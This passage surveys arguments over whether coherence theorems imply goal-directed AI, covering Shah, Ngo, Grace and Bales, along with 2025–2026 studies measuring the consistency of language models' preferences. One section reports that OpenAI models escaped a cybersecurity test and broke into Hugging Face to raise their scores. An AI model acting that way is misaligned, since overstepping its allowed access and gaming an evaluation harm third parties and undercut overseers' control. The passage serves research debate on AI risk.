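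Shah's construction is suspicious because its utility function is a copy of the policy, so nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent will do. By contrast, an observer who knew that the agent preferred to end up in San Jose could predict that it would take a direct taxi there from Berkeley if one became available at $50. A list of the agent's past actions would not help the observer make that prediction.

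Shah replied that he had suggested a similar definition in an earlier post, and that it proves too much as an argument for risk. Many people without technical training understand their laptops best as machines that want something, but that doesn't make laptops a takeover risk. He also considered the proposal compatible with his own, because he wanted arguments about risk to start from goal-directedness. Another commenter doubted that the definition would help with a new design. Researchers would have to work out how the system behaves before they could tell whether a utility function predicts it well, and by then they could check directly whether it is likely to deceive anyone.

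A related argument is that physical limits force real systems to be simpler than the worst cases Shah's construction allows. A policy with no pattern has to be stored as a table with an entry for every history. With two actions at each of 300 steps, the table would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a system can be simple without having goals, as in the case of a machine that twitches at random.

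### Can anyone observe incoherence?

The axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, including preferences between lotteries it will never face, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction concerns what humans will see an agent do over time. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tried to connect the two in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

He considers two definitions. Under the first, outcomes are whole histories of the universe. Every series of choices then fits some utility function, as in Shah's construction, and the taxi circle shows only that the agent prefers going in circles. Yudkowsky uses the circle as an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky must mean something else. Under the second definition, outcomes are snapshots of the world at one instant, each with a fixed value. A coherent agent always takes the action with the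 best expected results, counting both the next snapshot and those it can reach afterwards. An agent that pays to go round the three cities is therefore incoherent if it could have stayed in any of them.

Ngo finds that this second definition excludes some reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read a certain book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot can show whether this has happened, because the records may be lost or false. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

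The definition also fails to exclude what it should. An agent that returns to Berkeley is older than when it left, remembers the trip and may be sunburned, so it has not returned to the same state. People normally ignore such differences. They would call someone inconsistent for refusing an ice cream and accepting the same offer a second later, even though the person now remembers the first offer. But no theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about a memory or a sunburn. Philosophers of decision theory had already recognized that if any difference in circumstances makes two options distinct, no behavior can reveal intransitive preferences.

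Ngo later revised the post and added two further problems. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradiction. Observers also cannot infer an agent's beliefs from its behavior, so some bizarre set of prior beliefs will always make a finite record of its actions look sensible. He concluded that people should stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. In a note on the original version, he says he is no longer confident that the two definitions are useful, though he stands by the overall argument of *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*.

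A commenter proposed to fix this by treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. Two random sequences of a robot's twitches would then be one outcome, because no such process optimizes for exactly how a robot twitches, and no utility function could rank the sequence that occurred above the other. Ngo answered that this relies on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence then adds little.

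The repair deserves more credit than that, because it fits Yudkowsky's argument closely. His optimization process responds to losses, and a loss has to show up in something the process measures, such as the programmers' money. Relative to that measure, his prediction that the taxi rides will stop rules out some behavior, but not much. In the three-step example, it excludes one history out of eight and still allows the agent that never leaves Berkeley.

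### Did Shah attack the right claim?

In LessWrong's review of 2018 posts, one reviewer agreed that coherence does not imply goals but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever said it did. The reviewer read Yudkowsky as assuming an agent with goals and using the theorems to show that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. Shah accepted that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think, but replied that Yudkowsky's talks and essays seem to claim more, and that readers come away with the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky intended it.

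The reviewer also thought that goals would come with the abilities that make AI useful. Defending the world against dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans, and producing them is goal-directed behavior almost by definition. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes for people to follow but does not tend to seize resources. The reviewer answered that Google Maps works within a model that its makers supplied, whereas a general intelligence would build its own model and learn from it that resources are useful. Having a human carry out the plans would not help much, because a person who blindly follows a plan too complicated to understand is in effect part of the machine. This is a serious argument about what capable planners will be like, but it does not use a coherence theorem.

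Another critic objected to Shah's statement that all behavior can be rationalized as maximizing expected utility. The critic argued that the theorems have substantial content once one specifies resources and outcomes, and that limited resources are everywhere. Even a bacterium swimming in search of food has to use energy efficiently, so the theorems could yield predictions about it that experiments might refute. The critic added that the appeal to histories works less well when one knows what a system would do in other situations. Shah agreed with both points, but noted that someone who knows only that a system is intelligent does not know what it would do in other situations. He said he might change the title to a claim about AI risk, but the post would be essentially the same.

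Shah may have conceded too much on that last point. His construction already specifies what the agent would do after every history, and all 128 policies in the taxi example still pass. Knowing what the agent would do in other situations helps only if an experimenter can offer the same outcomes again in different combinations. Suppose an agent, starting fresh each time, chooses the circle over staying at home, staying at home over a single ride, and a single ride over the circle. No ranking of those three histories fits its choices. But if the experimenter's offer counts as part of the history, the agent never faces the same option twice and the contradiction disappears. So the theorems can rule out behavior here only after someone has decided which differences between histories to ignore.

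A year after writing the post, Shah agreed with another reviewer that it limits which kinds of argument for worrying about goal-directed AI are valid. He argues that the case for risk rests on intuitions and empirical claims, which people should defend as such and not present as consequences of a theorem. He does not claim that AI is safe, and he thinks humans are likely to build goal-directed agents. He has since become more inclined to expect powerful ones, because deep reinforcement learning now seems to him a more plausible way to build them.

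### Training as the missing premise

In 2026, a commenter on Shah's post argued that Shah had missed how the original argument works. Yudkowsky had pointed out that training penalizes agents that go in circles, and the commenter used this point against Shah's construction. An agent could in principle overwhelmingly prefer histories that contain circular trades, the commenter argued, but reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes would eliminate that preference.

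The commenter cited an incident from July 2026 as evidence that training has this effect in practice. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain information that helped them score higher. The commenter thought that models with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

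A reply divides the argument into two premises. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that the argument has to supply. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. According to the reply, Shah's point is that the argument needs the first premise, because a competent agent with a strange enough desire, such as to act at random without planning ahead, would not seek power or resources. Training on outcomes is a good reason to accept the first premise, and the reply's author agrees that developers already train AI systems this way. But that reason comes from how the systems are trained, not from the theorems.

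The reply is right about the logic, and the commenter is probably right about many current systems. Knowing that developers reward a model for results is a much better reason to expect it to pursue results than any theorem. However, this reason applies only to what the training rewards. Rewarding the agent in the taxi example for each ride would train it to go in circles, and a preference that never affects the score can survive training.

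The Hugging Face incident supports the claim about training more than the claim about coherence. The models kept working towards a higher score in circumstances their developers had not planned for, which is goal-directed behavior in Shah's rough sense. Shah never denied that people could build such systems. Commentators also disagree about what the incident implies for AI in general. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticizes those who attribute the attack to a general tendency of AI systems to seek power.

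In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah about whether the pressure towards coherence can itself create goals. According to the 2026 reply, future powerful systems will very likely care almost exclusively about outcomes, for several reasons besides training. But because no theorem requires this, developers might still be able to build a capable system that also cares about something else, a possibility the reply describes as important for alignment research.

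## Are AI systems pushed towards coherence, and how coherent are they?

Shah showed that a coherent agent need not have goals, but coherence could still make goals more likely. In her reply, Grace accepts that any behavior fits some utility function, but argues that AI systems are still pushed towards coherence, which will tend to make them more goal-directed.

### Where the pressure comes from

According to Grace, whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not just on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the classes. If the assistant just likes agreeing to things, nothing has gone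 wrong. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these aims differently each time, it has wasted money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace describes three ways such waste could make agents more coherent: the agent may reform itself, its designers or a selection process may favor coherence because it brings success, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Yudkowsky's argument relies mainly on the first two. The third, competition, could work even if nobody corrects any particular agent.

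She calls her reasons for expecting reform to produce goal-directed behavior only plausible hypotheses. A reformed agent will probably resemble its old self with fewer conflicts. If it used to be indifferent about trading for a red ball at any rate from ten to fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It will also stop undoing its own work, unlike a company that cycles through chief executives with different priorities. Reform should therefore rarely produce anything like Shah's twitching robot.

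The pressure towards coherence only applies to an agent that already has some preferences. AI Impacts, on a page written mainly by Grace, lists conditions for such an agent to reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, and the prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent. In the discussion of Grace's post, Shah agreed that the argument makes sense for an agent that already has goals in a weak sense. He doubted the earlier step, from intelligence to having any goals at all, which Grace had never taken coherence arguments to cover. Neither claimed to know how strong the pressure is.

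Grace doubts that an incoherent agent always has reason to reform. Suppose an agent buys an apple for $2, sells it for $1, and considers both trades fair. An outsider would say it lost a dollar, but the agent could infer that $1 and $2 are worth the same to it, so it has lost nothing. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by assuming that the agent consistently prefers more money to less. Without some such fixed standard, the agent can't tell from its own preferences which way to change. Still, Grace guesses that in practice incoherent creatures often do want to reform.

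The doubt does not apply to an agent's makers, because they have their own standard. But they will push the agent towards what they want, which is not quite the same as coherence. In another of Grace's examples, an agent values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. Its preferences are consistent, but an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a ball will still want to change an agent that buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday.

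Ngo's objection to Grace is that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. Grace locates preferences inside the agent, but she ends up describing them as tendencies to act in favor of certain outcomes, which are facts about behavior. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game character. People could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but an engineer who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers. Another commenter replied that a working system of health points would greatly help in deciding which patients to treat first, and Ngo agreed. The two examples suggest that we don't need a theory of an agent's internal workings to forecast roughly that it will not waste its resources, but that we do need one to say which goals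 it has acquired or how to design them.

### Reasons to expect only weak pressure

Grace points out that people remain inconsistent in Allais's experiment after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, so the pressure towards coherence cannot always be strong. Adam Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gives a more detailed case for doubt in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He argues that, for an advanced AI system, the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation would probably outweigh the benefits.

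One of his examples is a company board that votes by majority. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking, yet the board's preferences are circular. Companies face strong competition and still use majority votes, presumably because this rarely hurts them or because voting has other advantages.

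Bales thinks immunity to money pumps has little benefit because a money pump only does harm if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Such a person could often use fraud or force instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either. The drawbacks include the effort that developers could have spent on other abilities, and the computation needed to maximize expected utility over a detailed model of the world.

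He also notes a drawback for an AI system that designs a coherent successor. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, even though the original system prefers C. So the system may have a reason not to build a coherent successor, just as Grace's agent may have no reason to reform.

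Bales concludes that advanced AI may come closer to maximizing expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in situations it often faces or where exploitation is a serious risk. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim about large, specific violations. The board example fits Yudkowsky's claim less well, because anyone can foresee that majority voting will sometimes produce circular preferences. But a particular loss is harder to predict, and a board that kept paying to reverse the same decision would probably notice.

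1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, doubts that training for capability produces coherence at all. People who want more power to act in the world earn money, befriend powerful people and study, while those who want to become more coherent take long walks to reflect on what they have really wanted, or try very different things to see what they like. Pursuing coherence in this way can take up a whole life and accomplish nothing else. Because any mind has limited computing power, 1a3orn expects a trade-off between learning about the world and becoming more coherent.

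A commenter answered that tasks require coherence regardless of what kind of mind carries them out. A system that spends months on a complicated project has to direct all its actions towards finishing it, or it will keep undoing its own progress. 1a3orn largely agreed, but distinguished a process that stays on course from a trained model whose many learned habits have merged into one set of goals. Yudkowsky's prediction depends only on the first, because it is about losses that show up in behavior. The fear that a model will carry one hidden goal from task to task depends on something closer to the second.

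### Two meanings of inconsistency

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent AI models are, but some test whether a model's choices fit a utility function, while others test whether it gives the same answer each time. An agent can pass either test and fail the other. An agent that takes the three taxi rides from Berkeley back to Berkeley every morning is perfectly consistent, yet it wastes $150 a day and violates the axioms. An agent that plays rock-paper-scissors at random keeps changing its move, but if its opponent also plays at random, it violates no axiom because every move has the same expected utility.

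*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) separates random noise from persistent inconsistency in the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. It treats each numerical answer as the sum of three parts: the value implied by the best-fitting utility function, a persistent discrepancy from that value, and random noise that averages zero. Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers removes the noise but not the discrepancy.

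The researchers gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Some questions asked for the most that the person would pay for an item. Others presented two priced offers and asked how much one price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250. The first flight should then remain the better offer until its price rises by $100. If the model's direct estimate of that rise is $40, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

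Ford and colleagues found large, persistent inconsistencies, particularly between the two types of question. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this is not direct evidence about the models' own preferences. But a system that shops for a person would act on such estimates.

### Do the models' choices fit a utility function?

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They tested 23 models, the newest of which are now well behind the frontier, on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which of two outcomes it preferred, and the researchers repeated the questions with the order reversed. They then gave each outcome a utility that varies around a mean μ with a spread σ, so that

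P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Φ converts the gap between the means into a probability. The probability is 50% when the means are equal and about 84% when the gap equals the square root.

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with a quarter if answers were random. Utilities fitted to the models' preferences also predicted choices better in more capable models. As capability increased, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average of its outcomes' utilities. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

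These trends are what we would expect if Yudkowsky's thesis were true, but the method limits what they prove. A model that answers at random because it is indifferent violates no axiom, yet its sampled answers will often form circles. Circles may therefore become rarer partly because larger models answer more decisively. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as their sign of completeness, but a forced choice cannot distinguish a preference from a preferential gap, because a model with a gap must also pick an option. The experiment therefore does not settle Thornley's dispute with defenders of completeness.

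Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the use of a single ranking to describe a language model's preferences. They asked seven models with downloadable weights to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They presented every pair in both orders and in four wordings. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B made choices that fit no single ranking. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

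Their statistical test also checks for a subtler failure. If a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 90% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task failed by more than the test's allowance for noise. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking did, as if the model used one of several rankings for each answer.

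This objection to *Utility Engineering* is weaker than it looks, because the test assumes equally noisy utilities for all items, while Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A and B have precise utilities of 2 and 1, while C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The formula then gives A a near-certain win over B but only a 69% chance against C, which fails the test even though there is a single ranking. But unequal noise cannot explain a genuine cycle of majority choices, such as the one GPT-OSS 20B produced.

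Results also depend on the subject. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each faced 12 sets of moral choices, which varied in severity and in the order of the options. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12. Some tests supply the standard in advance. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) told models to maximize money when testing continuity and independence, which measures whether a model can apply a rule rather than whether its own preferences obey one.

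### Do models act on these preferences?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted on average 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

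The ranking made no detectable difference to the quality of the work. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could have done better, because telling them directly to make an effort produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some consequences, and did worse work when winning would fund something harmful.

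If the fitted utilities described what the models were trying to achieve, the lack of extra effort would be a predictable waste. A simpler explanation is that the utilities summarize how models answer questions about outcomes, and those answers have little influence on how hard the models work. Either way, a good fit to a utility function is poor evidence of goal-directed behavior, as Shah would expect. This also weakens any attempt to use *Utility Engineering* to support Grace, whose argument is about the preferences that produce an agent's behavior.

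### Errors that vary between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. The group, which includes researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program, ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times in most experiments. They divided its error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that average:

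error = bias² + variance.

They measure incoherence as variance divided by error. A model scores 0 if it always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires.

Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Even on the same question, longer attempts had more scattered errors than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a procedure for minimizing a mathematical function, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. Averaging several answers reduced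 variance in proportion to their number, but a system acting in the world usually cannot undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that their technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. The measure is variance as a share of total error, so a model can reduce both bias and variance and still score as more incoherent. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.01 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.05, but incoherence rises from 25% to 80%. RobertM also thinks that the paper overstated the trend in incoherence with model size, and that a small network's failure to imitate a procedure is not evidence about what a capable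 system would try to do.

The researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". They maintain that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent, and that the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence is robust. Another critic suggests that this link may come from the questions rather than the models, because some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible.

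The definition of incoherence matters more for Yudkowsky's thesis than the trend does. His standard example of incoherence, an agent that takes the taxi circle every day, would score 0 on this measure because it makes the same mistake each time. Erratic errors are hard to predict individually, which is compatible with his claim that humans will not foresee specific violations. But people can still expect errors of some kind, which counts against his further advice to reason about such an agent as if it were coherent.

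### Do the inconsistencies cost anything?

Yudkowsky's thesis concerns inconsistencies that leave an agent worse off, but in most of these experiments a model loses nothing by answering inconsistently. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, come closer to testing this. They had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and risk. The models rejected strictly dominated options and ranked the investments with near-perfect transitivity. But moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two.

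These effects changed the models' choices only when two options were nearly equal in value, where a wrong choice loses the least value. Yudkowsky's argument predicts this pattern, but the support is modest because the bad options were easy to recognize and each choice was a single immediate answer. Buchanan and Foster warn that a trading partner could drain money from a model with circular preferences, but they looked for circles in the model's choices and did not run a series of trades.

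The inconsistencies that Ford and colleagues found are harder to dismiss as harmless. A seller who knows that a shopping system values a flight more highly under one type of question could arrange for it to face that question. This weakness is foreseeable and could cost the user money. It does not refute the thesis, because nothing in the study suggests that developers had trained these models on the financial results of such answers. If developers start to train shopping agents on how much money their users save, Yudkowsky's argument implies that the agents' valuations under the two types of question should move closer together. Researchers could check this by asking the same agents the study's questions before and after the training.
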